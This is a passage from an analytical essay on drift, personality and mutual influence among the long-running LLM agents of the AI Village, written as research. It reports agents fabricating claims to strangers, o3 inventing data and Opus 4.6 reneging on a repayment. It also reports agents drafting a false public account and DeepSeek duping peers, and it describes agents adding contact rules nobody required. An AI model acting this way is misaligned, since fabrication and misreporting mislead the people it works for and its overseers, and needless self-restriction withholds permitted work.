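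It is closer to value drift than anything in the emails, because the model and the goal stayed the same while Opus 4.6 stopped giving weight to its promise. But the situation changed a lot in those two days. Opus 4.6 had also come to see ordinary requests for repayment as coercion, and an agent that values keeping its word might still refuse to pay if it believes it is being extorted. The goal of earning mana explains the bet against repayment, but that belief doesn't.

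The agents then gave the public a false account of the affair. Three of them drafted a post claiming that Manifold users had spontaneously restored Opus 4.6's balance after the theft. As floomf2653 points out, the users had paid Manifold's Ṁ10 message fee to tell Opus 4.6 to repay its debt. The agents presented these demands as support, much as Sonnet 4.5 had presented a refusal as an endorsement.

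The draft also falsely claimed that someone had impersonated Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had found its own messages about repaying the loan and did not remember sending them. The agents had since settled on a story about a pressure campaign, which the messages contradicted, so Opus 4.5 concluded that someone else had sent them.

### Copying errors or a weaker regard for truth

The main change by October was the task, which now rewarded impressive claims to strangers who had no easy way to check them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's record can look like drift, because it had been in the Village for more than six months when the outreach began, and Tekofsky had thought it the most truthful agent until she read its emails. But it had already made false claims about its shop in the summer. Haiku 4.5 joined on 22 October, two days after the poverty goal started, and invented much the same things, so a long time in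 the Village was not necessary for this behavior.

Long-running agents may lose some scruples. In the interview, Tekofsky mentions that Claude agents with fresh memories refused to open a Twitter account, some because they considered it unethical, and that the Village's long-running agents sometimes don't object when fresh ones do. However, the staff had helped the long-running agents set up their accounts, which may have led them to consider the accounts acceptable. In Opus 4's last days in the Village, its memory still listed an "internal restriction" against creating social media accounts.

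Tekofsky compares the growth of the claims within each campaign to a game of telephone that the agents play with their own notes, and doesn't think they were being dishonest. Copying can strengthen a claim, since "reviewed" easily becomes "validated" in a summary and "validated" becomes "in use". But it doesn't explain where the addiction programmes came from, or the teachers and hospitals in the game emails. It also doesn't explain why Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool. Opus 4.1's memory, which was in its prompt at the time, contained Heifer's refusal next to Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof.

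Even so, the agent may have been accurate at first only because the facts were still in its context, so the later inventions don't show that it had come to care less about the truth. If sending an email takes five to eight actions, an agent can send five to eight emails in a 40-action session, which is close to the point where the game emails became inaccurate. The agent would then have consolidated its memory and written the next batch from a short note. This is a guess, and the 40-action limit comes from a 2026 description of the scaffold, but the dated memories would show whether the first inventions came just after a consolidation.

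The same records could help show whether the false claims grew because the agents copied earlier ones or because they gave less weight to accuracy. A researcher would put each agent's emails in order and compare every draft with the memory, chat and recent events then in the prompt, to see which false claims were already there and which were new. If copying caused the growth, most false claims should already have been in the prompt, and the number of new ones per email should have stayed roughly level. If the agent was giving less weight to accuracy, it should have invented more per email as the campaign went on, even when the prompt contained the correct facts.

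New fabrications could still become more frequent only because the agent sees its own exaggerated emails and continues in the same style. To rule this out, the researcher could take the agent's memory from the end of the campaign, delete the false claims and the sample emails, and give what remains to new copies of the same model. The copies would then do an unrelated task in which exaggerating would benefit them, such as reporting their own test scores. If they exaggerated more than copies given the memory from before the campaign, the remaining notes would have changed how the agent treats the truth in general.

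## Personality differences between the models

The failures in the earlier cases differ by company. OpenAI's o3 invented data and worked on spreadsheets nobody needed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed bugs, and Anthropic's Claude agents exaggerated their results. By September 2025, AI Digest was describing such differences as personalities, meaning patterns in what an agent writes and does. A trait that an agent has had since its first day is not drift, so it matters whether these personalities came with the models or developed in the Village.

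### The character sketches of September 2025

On 5 September 2025 Tekofsky published light-hearted sketches of the 11 models that had spent more than a day in the Village, grouped by company. She called OpenAI's models "mildly confused spreadsheet enthusiasts", Anthropic's "earnest and agreeable work horses", and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's only model in the group, an "ambitious tortured soul". Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had so far been bland.

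Some of these descriptions rest on more evidence than others.

| Agent | Sketch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | The first sleeps all day, the second floods the chat | Observed incidents; a later count confirmed that GPT-4.1 was talkative |
| o3 | Makes things up and tends spreadsheets | Many documented incidents, but no rate |
| GPT-5 | Seems free of its predecessors' faults | Impression after 18 days |
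| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slow, kind and always on task | Impression |
| Claude Opus 4 | Top contributor, but inflates its results | The staff's count of merch sales; a rough estimate that it at least doubled its results |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Much like Opus 4 | Impression |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Despairing at first, then undaunted | Its published plea and its memory |
| Grok 4 | Bland, with walls of text in its memory | Impression after about a week |

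Later counts support the description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as slow, at least compared with a newer model. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky reports that it played 8 games in a chess tournament while Claude Opus 4.5 played 15, and made 8 exhibits for a digital museum while Opus 4.5 made 18.

During the merch contest, Opus 4 briefly adopted the persona of a villain from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons after a visitor in the chat suggested it. This episode in the sketches therefore had little to do with the model.

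### Counting words over 24 weeks

Later that month, Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* analysed the chat messages of 12 agents, the same 11 plus o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 had each run for more than 200 hours, up to a maximum of 286. The other eight had run for between 2 and 50 hours.

The simplest measures were words per message and messages per hour. GPT-4.1 wrote the longest messages and Grok 4 the shortest. GPT-4.1 also sent the most messages per hour, apart from o4-mini, which spammed the chat for the two hours it was there. Tekofsky attributes the differences in message rate mostly to the scaffold and to how fast each company's servers responded, so they are weak evidence of personality.

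Tekofsky used two word lists to measure emotional tone. The first, VADER, gives words positive or negative scores, which are used to calculate how much of a text is positive, neutral or negative. All the agents' language was mostly neutral, and less than 6% of any agent's language was negative. GPT-4o and o1 were the most positive, and Grok 4 was the least positive and most negative. The second list, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, links words to emotions. The agents often used words related to anticipation and trust, but rarely used words related to joy and used almost none related to disgust.

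They also rarely expressed surprise, as Tekofsky later explained in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*. When she asked agents with fresh memories to surprise each other as much as possible, they started building random number generators.

The word counts only partly match the description of Gemini. Its language was barely more negative than o3's and less negative than that of Claude Opus 4.1, which nobody had described as despairing. But Gemini's negative language peaked around 15 July, six days after its plea for help, and an average over several months can obscure two bad weeks. Counting words also does not reliably distinguish despair from a routine report that a test has failed.

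Tekofsky measured vocabulary by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as an agent writes more, because common words recur, so Tekofsky plotted it against each agent's total word count. The agents lay close to a smooth curve, except for o3, whose vocabulary was unusually varied. This might be connected with o3's success in debates and in Diplomacy, a game of negotiation. But o3 also filled its messages with file names and hashes, and if the count included these, nearly every one would have counted as a new word.

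GPT-5 appeared to be the most formal agent. It wrote the longest sentences, used the least slang and never used contractions. Two of these measures overlap, because avoiding contractions makes sentences longer. Claude Opus 4 wrote the shortest sentences.

Tekofsky concluded that OpenAI's models stood out in style and Anthropic's in getting things done, but she warned that the finding about OpenAI could be due to chance. OpenAI had made 6 of the 12 models, so the probability that its models would lead on three given measures by chance was (1/2)³, or 12.5%. A coincidence is more likely than that because Tekofsky highlighted three of about eight measures. If the eight were independent, an OpenAI model would lead on at least three of them by chance about 86% of the time.

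The agents also wrote their messages at different times. GPT-4o and o1, the two most positive agents, wrote all of theirs in the first two weeks of the charity fundraiser, when the project was new and people were cheering the agents on. Comparing them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's messages from the same two weeks would show whether these two were unusually cheerful or all the agents were cheerful early on.

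### The personality tests

On 22 September 2025 the staff told the agents to spend a week taking personality tests. The Big Five test scores a person on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Myers-Briggs test sorts people into 16 types, each with a four-letter code.

According to AI Digest's *Take a bunch of personality tests!*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 89% for conscientiousness and 84% for agreeableness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 both tested as ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging). Gemini 2.5 Pro tested as ENTJ, which differs only in replacing "feeling" with "thinking". GPT-5 scored in the 4th percentile for extraversion and the 99th for emotional stability.

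o3 answered "neutral" to everything. It skipped the 181 questions of one test altogether by pasting a web address that ended in 181 threes, the code for a neutral answer, and the site displayed its results. Grok 4 tried to do the same but had trouble typing web addresses.

The matching types are weaker evidence of a shared Claude personality if Tekofsky's account is right. In an interview in early 2026, she said that the Claudes decided what personality they had and, because they knew the tests from their training, picked the answers that would produce it. She also remembered the OpenAI models answering "neutral" throughout. This is true of o3, but GPT-5 could hardly have reached the 4th and 99th percentiles that way.

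Tekofsky thought that only Gemini 2.5 Pro took the tests properly. Its chain of thought showed it searching its memory for answers. When asked about order and chaos, for instance, it considered how tidy it liked its computer to be and whether its bugs made it disorganised.

The ENFJ results therefore show that two Claudes had a similar idea of the character they should present. They may not have reached it independently, since they were posting their results in the same chat. Opus 4.1 got ENFJ again on a 375-question test at the end of the week, but by then it could base its answers on the earlier result.

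If Gemini's memory changed, its test results would probably change too, but a Claude that planned its answers could get the same result every year, no matter how much its behaviour changed.

### Character from training

A model's character is stable partly because of its training, which every copy of the model shares. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* contrasts character training with prompting a model to play a role. A prompt can change a model's manner a good deal, but the effect isn't stable. Character training puts traits and values into the weights, so they affect every conversation.

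Anthropic's 2025 work on *persona vectors* gave researchers a way to look for such traits inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to extract a trait from them. Starting from a description of the trait, a program collects examples in which the model shows it and examples in which it doesn't. It then averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

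v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To monitor the trait, researchers measure how far the activations for a new response point in that direction. To change it, they add βv to the activations while the model is writing, using a positive β to strengthen the trait or a negative β to weaken it. Anthropic's examples were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The last two seem similar to how the Village's Claudes and o3 behave, but nobody has measured these vectors in the Village's agents.

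Later researchers asked whether the method also works for ordinary personality traits and for actions. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites findings that directions for the Big Five detect traits well but are less effective at changing them. The directions also overlap, so a push towards one trait may affect another. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) compares how a model talks with what it does, such as how many dollars it gives away in an economic game.

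*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the work most relevant to drift. The researchers had three models with public weights play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations. In all three, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that companies train models to be. Models stayed near this default during coding and other practical tasks, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's nature, and sometimes behaved in bizarre or harmful ways as a result. When the researchers pushed a model far enough from the default, it often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

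Gemini 2.5 Pro's manifesto could be compared to what Lu and colleagues call "persona drift", but they did not study Gemini, and outsiders cannot read its activations. Outsiders could read those of Kimi K2.6, whose weights are public. Persona drift is also a shift within one conversation, so it would become lasting behavioural drift in a Village agent only if something carried it into later sessions.

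### Character from memory and from other agents

An agent's memory could preserve such a shift. Tekofsky argues that what agents write about themselves and how they phrase it shape their personality.

A short description of a character can have a large effect on an agent's behavior. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave agents different personality files and let them post on a social network for AI agents. The "Explainer" averaged 261 words per post, and the "Oracle", whose file included an instruction to speak rarely, averaged 9. Village agents write their own descriptions, usually without meaning to create a character, so the effect on them may be smaller.

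The effects of memory and training are hard to separate because the model writes its own memory. In the summer of 2026, the Village's GPT-5.6 agents began restricting their own contact with people more strictly than the staff required. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was outreach to other AI agents. The rules probably made Luna more reserved, but a model that was already reserved would also be more likely to write them.

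The other agents are a third influence, since most of what an agent reads in the chat comes from them. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting*, Kozobarich describes a brainstorming session about tasks for human helpers. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a more feasible scavenger hunt. The agents called each other's ideas "brilliant" and kept adding to them. Five minutes later they had planned to bury time capsules around the world, set up a network of environmental sensors and hold events across 24 time zones. An observer who read only one agent's messages might have called that agent grandiose without seeing that the whole group was encouraging it.

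### Does the personality belong to the model?

In an interview, Tekofsky describes the Claude Opus and Sonnet models as very similar from one version to the next. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 gave their first blog essays the same title, and both essays were about what it is like to wonder whether one is conscious. Haiku 4.5 was the exception and constantly urged itself to hurry. Tekofsky suspects it knows that it is Anthropic's fast model.

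Kozobarich and Horwitz found that the two Geminis of early 2026 both gave grand names to small problems and felt persecuted. Gemini 3 Pro preferred military language, calling its tasks "operations" and describing clearing its inbox as a "war of attrition". It was also more inclined to believe it was in a simulation.

But observers can describe the same agent differently. Less than two weeks before the Village's newsletter published Kozobarich and Horwitz's article, Tekofsky wrote there that Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress. Both accounts may be accurate, since an agent can complain of a hostile system and keep working. Still, people who already think of Geminis as dramatic may notice the drama more. Researchers could reduce this bias by removing the agents' names from their messages and asking readers to sort the messages by model family.

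According to AI Digest's profiles, Gemini 2.5 Pro has sent 21 chat messages an hour and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 3, although they take computer actions at almost the same rate (176 and 169 an hour). Gemini 2.5 Pro's message count is higher partly because it posted hundreds of nearly identical messages announcing that it would wait. The two agents also had different goals and worked in the Village over different periods.

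OpenAI's models have varied even more. GPT-4o was sleepy and GPT-4.1 was hyperactive. By early 2026, Tekofsky thought GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had less distinct personalities than their predecessors. But GPT-5.1 seemed unusually concerned with ethics and wrote ethical rules for itself. She did not know whether this concern came from the model or from something in its memory.

For nearly every agent, it is uncertain whether a habit comes from the model's training or from the agent's own history, because the Village has usually had only one copy of each model. The staff did run a duplicate of Claude Opus 4.5, but in a different scaffold. A habit shared by two Claudes with separate memories probably comes from training, since both are unlikely to develop it by accident, but a newer Claude also reads what older ones post and may learn the habit from them. The best evidence comes from runs in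 which agents started with fresh memories. In those runs o3 still invented data, which suggests that this habit comes from training, but the Claudes refused to open Twitter accounts, which long-running agents sometimes agree to do. Training therefore seems to explain some of an agent's habits but not all.

*Emergence World* (2026) better separates the effect of the model from that of its surroundings. It describes five simulated worlds of ten agents each, all with the same rules, roles and starting conditions. In four of the worlds, all the agents use one model, a different one in each world, and the fifth has a mixture. If a trait appeared in a model's own world and stayed with that model in the mixed one, it would be hard to attribute to the agents around it.

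### Why a difference between models is not drift

In her review of 2025, Tekofsky writes that the agents "developed distinct proclivities that overrode explicit instructions over time". This implies both that the agents differ from one another and that each agent changed. If GPT-5 writes long sentences all year and Claude Opus 4 writes short ones, the two are very different, but neither has drifted. The sketches and statistics mostly support the claim that the agents differ.

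To find drift, researchers have to compare an agent with its own past. Tekofsky's plot of Gemini's negative language makes this comparison, but it shows a temporary peak in July 2025. If Gemini had remained that negative for months, this would have been behavioural drift, but calling it value drift would also require some sign that Gemini had begun to pursue different things.

Repeating the personality tests would be a poor way to detect either. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) tests how simulated people's personalities change after major life events, and counts only changes larger than the random variation in the model's answers. Research on humans suggests these changes should be only about 0.035 to 0.14 points on the answer scale. In a ten-question test, changing one answer by one point moves the average by 0.1, so chance could easily produce a shift of that size. The models also tended to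 make their characters more agreeable after an event, even when research on humans suggested the opposite. A Village agent whose memory includes major events might score as more agreeable for the same reason.

Researchers could learn more by giving an agent the same practical task every few months, such as reporting on a program that failed some of its tests. They would need to repeat the task several times on each occasion to see how much the reports varied by chance. If Claude Opus 4 had described the failures accurately in its first month but regularly concealed them in its sixth, that would be a change in the agent, whereas exaggeration from the start would be part of its character.

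## Models that joined, left and influenced one another

Researchers can compare an agent with its own past only if it stays in the Village. Nineteen models took part in 2025, and eight had left by the end of the year, including all of the original four except Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of the apparent change in "the agents" that year is therefore a change in which agents were present.

### Arrivals and departures

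The table's dates up to mid-November 2025 come from AI Digest's timeline. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account written during the Substack goal, helps to date the changes in the weeks after that because it lists the agents that had started a blog, including Gemini 3 Pro and o3.

| Date | Joined | Left | Why they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o | | |
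| 15–24 April | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Replaced during the fundraiser |
| 22 May | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Replaced by o4-mini |
| 23 May | Claude Opus 4 | o4-mini | Replaced by Opus 4 |
| 18 August | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 | | |
| 8 September | | Claude Opus 4 | Probably succeeded by Opus 4.1 |
| 30 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | |
| 22 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 | | |
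| 29 October | | Grok 4 | Could not use the tools |
| Mid-November | GPT-5.1 | | |
| 17–28 November | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | o3 | Kept spreading false information |
| By the end of December | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 | | |
| February 2026 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Probably shut down by its maker |
| 9 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | | |
| By early April | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | | |
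| Late April | Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 | | |

Tekofsky explains two of these departures in her review of 2025. Grok 4 could not work out the format for calling tools. It lasted ten weeks, and in October Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to build Grok 4's personal website. The staff removed o3 after it repeatedly spread invented information for months.

Binksmith adds that some agents leave because the company that made the model shuts it down, though he doesn't say which agents. He wrote in June 2026 that the staff had not needed to retire a struggling or disruptive agent for many months, so a shutdown is the most likely reason Claude 3.7 Sonnet left that February.

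The Village grew quickly in 2026 because the staff add each new frontier model from a leading developer. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a November 2026 profile of DeepSeek-V3.2, lists 62 agents. The last 14 on the list appear to have left. They are 11 of the 19 models of 2025, a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, and two versions of a leader that the agents trained. The other 48 probably include agents in a smaller side Village open to the public.

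Claude 3 Opus probably joined the Village in the autumn of 2026, based on its place in the list. Anthropic had released the model in March 2024, a year before the Village began.

### How removals make a group look steadier

Suppose five agents make 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 false claims a week, an average of 6. If the staff remove the agent that makes 18, a chart of the average will show a fall to 3, even though no agent's behavior has changed.

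Removals can also hide drift through survivorship bias. If most agents get worse the longer they stay, and the staff remove those that deteriorate most, the agents with the longest tenure will be the ones that deteriorated least. A chart of false claims against tenure could then be nearly flat even though a typical agent would have got worse if it had stayed. In the Village, o3's record stops after about seven months, so nobody knows how it would have behaved in its tenth.

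The bias is probably modest, because the staff have kept agents that behaved badly. These include Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reports of imaginary bugs misled other agents, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which the staff describe in *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* as the most misaligned model in the Village. Older models also leave when their makers shut them down, but those shutdowns don't depend on how the models behave in the Village. Still, o3 produced so many of the known inventions of 2025 that removing it alone could have changed the group's average considerably.

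### Early and late 2025

In her review, Tekofsky compares the agents of spring 2025 with those of the following winter. She finds GPT-5.2 better than o3, Gemini 3 Pro better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The early agents often made things up, got stuck or strayed from their tasks within minutes or hours. The later ones were more truthful and stayed on task longer, although they often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

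The agents' ideas about themselves also changed. In early 2025, some of them occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend their own events and experiments in person. By the end of the year, they more often assumed they were being trained or tested. On New Year's Eve, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its chain of thought that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation".

This is good evidence that newer models did better in the Village than older ones, but it doesn't show that any agent improved, because each comparison is between two agents with different weights and memories. The group's outlook on what its members were could also shift without either of the following agents changing its mind. o3 offered to come to Dolores Park in June, and Gemini 3 Pro, which joined in November, wrote about a simulation.

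Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in the Village in both spring and winter, so their records could show whether individual agents changed, as well as the mix of models. A researcher could search their chains of thought, month by month, for plans to appear somewhere in person and for mentions of a simulation. If both agents had moved from making such plans to mentioning a simulation, something in their surroundings or memories probably caused it. The newer models would account for the whole shift if neither agent had changed in this way.

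The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a newer model from that of a shorter stay. Claude Opus 4.5 played nearly twice as many chess games as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it had only a few weeks of notes in its memory, while the older agent had eight months. Old notes can distract an agent, as they did o3. The tournament alone isn't enough to establish Tekofsky's reading, but it is probably right, since she had already described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as slow in September.

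Replacement can also make two agents look like one. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 overlapped for three weeks and behaved much alike. When Opus 4 left on 8 September, the memory of its 52 supposed benchmarks left with it, but someone who thought of "Opus" as a single agent might not have noticed any change.

### Why the records cannot separate tenure from date

Suppose researchers had a perfect record of every agent's behaviour and wanted to know whether agents get worse as they stay. A simple model of the behaviour would be:

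behaviour = model effect + b × tenure + g × date

The model effect is each agent's baseline. The number b is how much an agent's behaviour changes with each month it spends in the Village. The number g is how much every agent's behaviour changes with each calendar month, regardless of when it joined. Such changes may occur because the staff have improved the scaffold or because websites have become harder to use. The problem is that tenure is the date minus the joining date.

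This example uses real joining dates but invented scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April 2025 (month 0) and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 9 March 2026 (about month 10.5). Each score is the percentage of an agent's bug reports that nobody can reproduce.

| | 9 May 2026 (month 12.5) | 9 September 2026 (month 16.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% after 12.5 months | 53% after 16.5 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% after 2 months | 45% after 6 months |

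Both agents got worse by 8 percentage points in four months. At least three explanations fit all four scores exactly.

| Explanation | b | g | Model effect, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model effect, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get worse as they stay | 2 | 0 | 20 | 33 |
| Conditions get worse for everyone | 0 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Agents improve, but conditions get worse faster | −1 | 3 | 20 | 1.5 |

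The three explanations all give 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in September. The first gives 33 + 2 × 6, the second gives 12 + 2 × 16.5, and the third gives 1.5 − 1 × 6 + 3 × 16.5.

There are infinitely many such explanations. Choose any number c, add it to b, subtract it from g, and add c × joining date to each agent's model effect. The prediction changes by

c × joining date + c × (date − joining date) − c × date = 0

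for every agent on every date. To get from the second explanation to the first, for instance, c is 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's model effect rises by 2 × 10.5 = 21, from 12 to 33, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stays the same because its joining date is 0.

Researchers also can't rank these models unless they can separate the effect of tenure from that of date. If conditions are getting worse over time, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better model, with a baseline of 12 against 20. If agents get worse the longer they stay, it is the worse model, with a baseline of 33, and looks better only because it arrived later.

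More data of the same kind doesn't help, because further months only extend the same straight lines and each new agent adds its own model effect that researchers must also estimate. Demographers have the same problem separating the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth.

Only steady change is ambiguous in this way. If every agent, no matter when it joined, made many more errors in its second month than in its first, and those errors then levelled off, the change would depend on how long an agent had been in the village, not on the date. If one agent's errors jumped on a day when no other agent's did, the cause would be specific to that agent.

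Measuring tenure in running hours could separate the effect of an agent's tenure from the effect of the date, but only if the date's effect is steady. The Village went from two hours a day to three in July 2025 and to four in October, so an agent's hours did not rise evenly with the date. But the total hours the Village has run are the same for every agent on a given day. If conditions changed faster when the Village ran for longer each day, perhaps because more shared files piled up, the two effects would again be indistinguishable.

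A second copy of the same model would help more. If two copies joined ten months apart and behaved differently on the same day, the cause would be tenure or chance events in their separate histories, since the model effect would be the same for both. The Village has normally run only one instance of each model, so the "model effect" in the equation also includes whatever happened to that one agent in its first weeks and was saved in its memory.

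Tekofsky says that retired agents can return with their memories intact, and one that did could also help explain drift. An agent that returned after six months would have gained no experience while away, so if it behaved differently as soon as it came back, the likely causes would be its new surroundings or an update to its model.

### How agents influence one another

The agents read each other's messages all day, and what one writes can change what another does. The equation also leaves out this influence.

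During the games week of August 2025, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone, according to Tekofsky. When her team repeated the goal without letting the agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found. A researcher who saw only the original week might have concluded that the agents were good at choosing games.

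Agents can also stop work early by copying one another. Kozobarich observed that once an agent announced it was wrapping up for the day, others did the same. In such a case, several agents seem to lose interest in the goal at once, but only one may have decided to stop.

Agents can talk each other out of true beliefs. In a sabotage game that Kozobarich describes, some agents had to secretly slip references to eggs into a shared program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything. Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped log, but some agents couldn't find the message, and by the end of the day the group had begun to doubt its own records. Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

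Some influence has been deliberate and well meant. On 29 September 2025 the staff asked the agents to spend a week giving each other therapy for their recurring problems. The model-written summary in AI Digest's timeline describes the results as "genuine behavioral breakthroughs" and notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept productively silent for more than 175 minutes. But the therapy did not stop the group from blaming its tools, since the following week's summary describes the agents constantly battling platform bugs that were mostly their own mistakes.

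### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as persuaders

Two agents stand out for their influence on the others. AI Digest studied them in *Persuasion in the AI Village* (2026), subtitled "Numbermaxxing, patternmaxxing and evangelizing". The first two terms describe DeepSeek-V3.2 well.

DeepSeek spent the summer and autumn of 2026 trying to build relationships with agents outside the Village and awarded itself points for them. It once reported a relationship quality of "84.25 points (210.625% enhanced)". GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 repeatedly warned it about scoring relationships, and it apologised but kept doing it. It also tried to apply an invented performance score to Gemini 2.5 Pro while Gemini was recovering from its belief in a hostile adversary, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along with this.

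DeepSeek invented one of these patterns during the sabotage game. It noticed irregular spacing in some of GPT-5's code, assigned the letters E and G to the spaces, and presented the resulting string, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, as a possible hidden reference to eggs. The code contained no such message, but the group voted GPT-5 out.

The staff report that DeepSeek has the highest detected rate of duping other agents. This may be partly because it addresses them so often. An agent that makes many requests and announcements will mislead others more often, even if each of its claims is no more convincing than anyone else's. AI Digest measures how much each agent directs others and how much they direct it. DeepSeek scores +1.0 an hour, the highest of 16 agents, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at +0.3.

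Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures support the same conclusion. AI Digest's profile, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, records 155 requests that Gemini made to other agents, who agreed to 97% of them and followed through on 86%. Gemini agrees to their requests about equally often, so neither its readiness to agree nor its success in getting others to agree is unusual. When almost every agent agrees to requests, an agent can spread a mistake without any special skill.

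*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Aiello, 2026) reports controlled experiments with seven public-weight models on three language tasks. A model gave an answer, saw a different answer and an explanation from another model, and could then change its mind. Models often abandoned their first answer, and the size of the shift depended more on how susceptible the model was than on how persuasive the other model was. Some models that had been almost perfectly consistent when they worked alone were among the easiest to persuade, and small models could persuade large ones.

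*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) includes estimates for one speaker, Gemini 3.1, with several listeners. Zero means that the attempt at persuasion had no effect.

| Listener | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 0.67 | 0.48 | −0.30 |

Gemini strongly influenced Gemma, a smaller model from Google, in the first two environments, but in the third the effect was negative. Gemini had no clear effect on Sonnet 4.6 in any of them, although the uncertainty range in the first environment (−0.25 to +0.24) allows for a moderate effect in either direction. A single score for a model's persuasiveness therefore can't be expected to hold in a new group.

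Aiello's experiment also involved only one exchange at a time. In the Village, an agent may read the same claim every day and copy it into its memory, so influence could be stronger and last longer than in the experiment. But it could also be weaker, since a busy agent may not pay much attention to the chat.

### When one replacement changes everyone's surroundings

If eleven agents share a chat and the staff replace one, the other ten keep the same models, memories and goals, but they will read different messages and may behave differently as a result. The eleven agents are therefore not independent tests of whether agents drift.

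The end of 2025 shows how hard it can be to trace such an effect. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 arrived in the second half of November, o3 left on November 28, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had joined by the end of December. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had made fewer false claims in December than in early November, it might have learned from its own mistakes, but it could also have had fewer of o3's made-up claims to repeat or picked up better habits from Opus 4.5. It also had less reason to impress anyone, because the outreach campaigns had ended.

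The leading models and all the others have separate chat rooms, which adds another complication. When a company releases a better model, its previous best agent may move to the other room, where it has different colleagues even though the agent itself has not changed.

Researchers could also use the rooms to measure a new agent's influence, by comparing how behaviour changes in the room it joins with how it changes in the other room over the same weeks. A website redesign or a new scaffold would affect both rooms, so a change in only one would suggest that the newcomer caused it. The agents would still share code and could email each other, so some of the newcomer's influence might reach the second room and make the effect look smaller than it was. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison for many arrivals, because an agent in either room might change for unrelated reasons in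 the same week.

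## Changes in goals, tools and contact with people

Even when an agent's model and colleagues stay the same, it gets a new task every week or two. The staff have also changed agents' working hours, tools, instructions and the people they can talk to. Each of these changes can alter what an agent does, sometimes for months, even if the agent would have behaved as before under the old conditions.

### How different the goals are

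The five goals below, with dates from AI Digest's timeline, all fell within three months of 2025.

| Goal | Dates | How an agent can see progress | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete as many games as possible | 18–22 August | A score or a win on the screen | Its own bad moves and misclicks |
| Debate in two teams | 1–5 September | Another agent's verdict | Waiting for its turn to speak |
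| Run an experiment on human participants | 8–19 September | The number of responses | Strangers who don't respond |
| Reduce global poverty | 20–31 October | Hardly at all | Charities that don't reply |
| Create a popular daily puzzle game | From 3 November | The number of players | Faults in the game, lack of publicity |

If an agent devotes 90% of its actions to the goal in the games week and 50% during the experiment, it may still be just as persistent as before, because a game nearly always offers a next move, while an agent that has sent out a survey may have little to do except wait. Debates give each speaker a turn, which may help to explain why o3 ignored the games for most of a week and then won the debating competition two weeks later. Even so, according to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, the agents eventually stopped debating to document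 supposed bugs, although the staff repeatedly told them to return to the debates.

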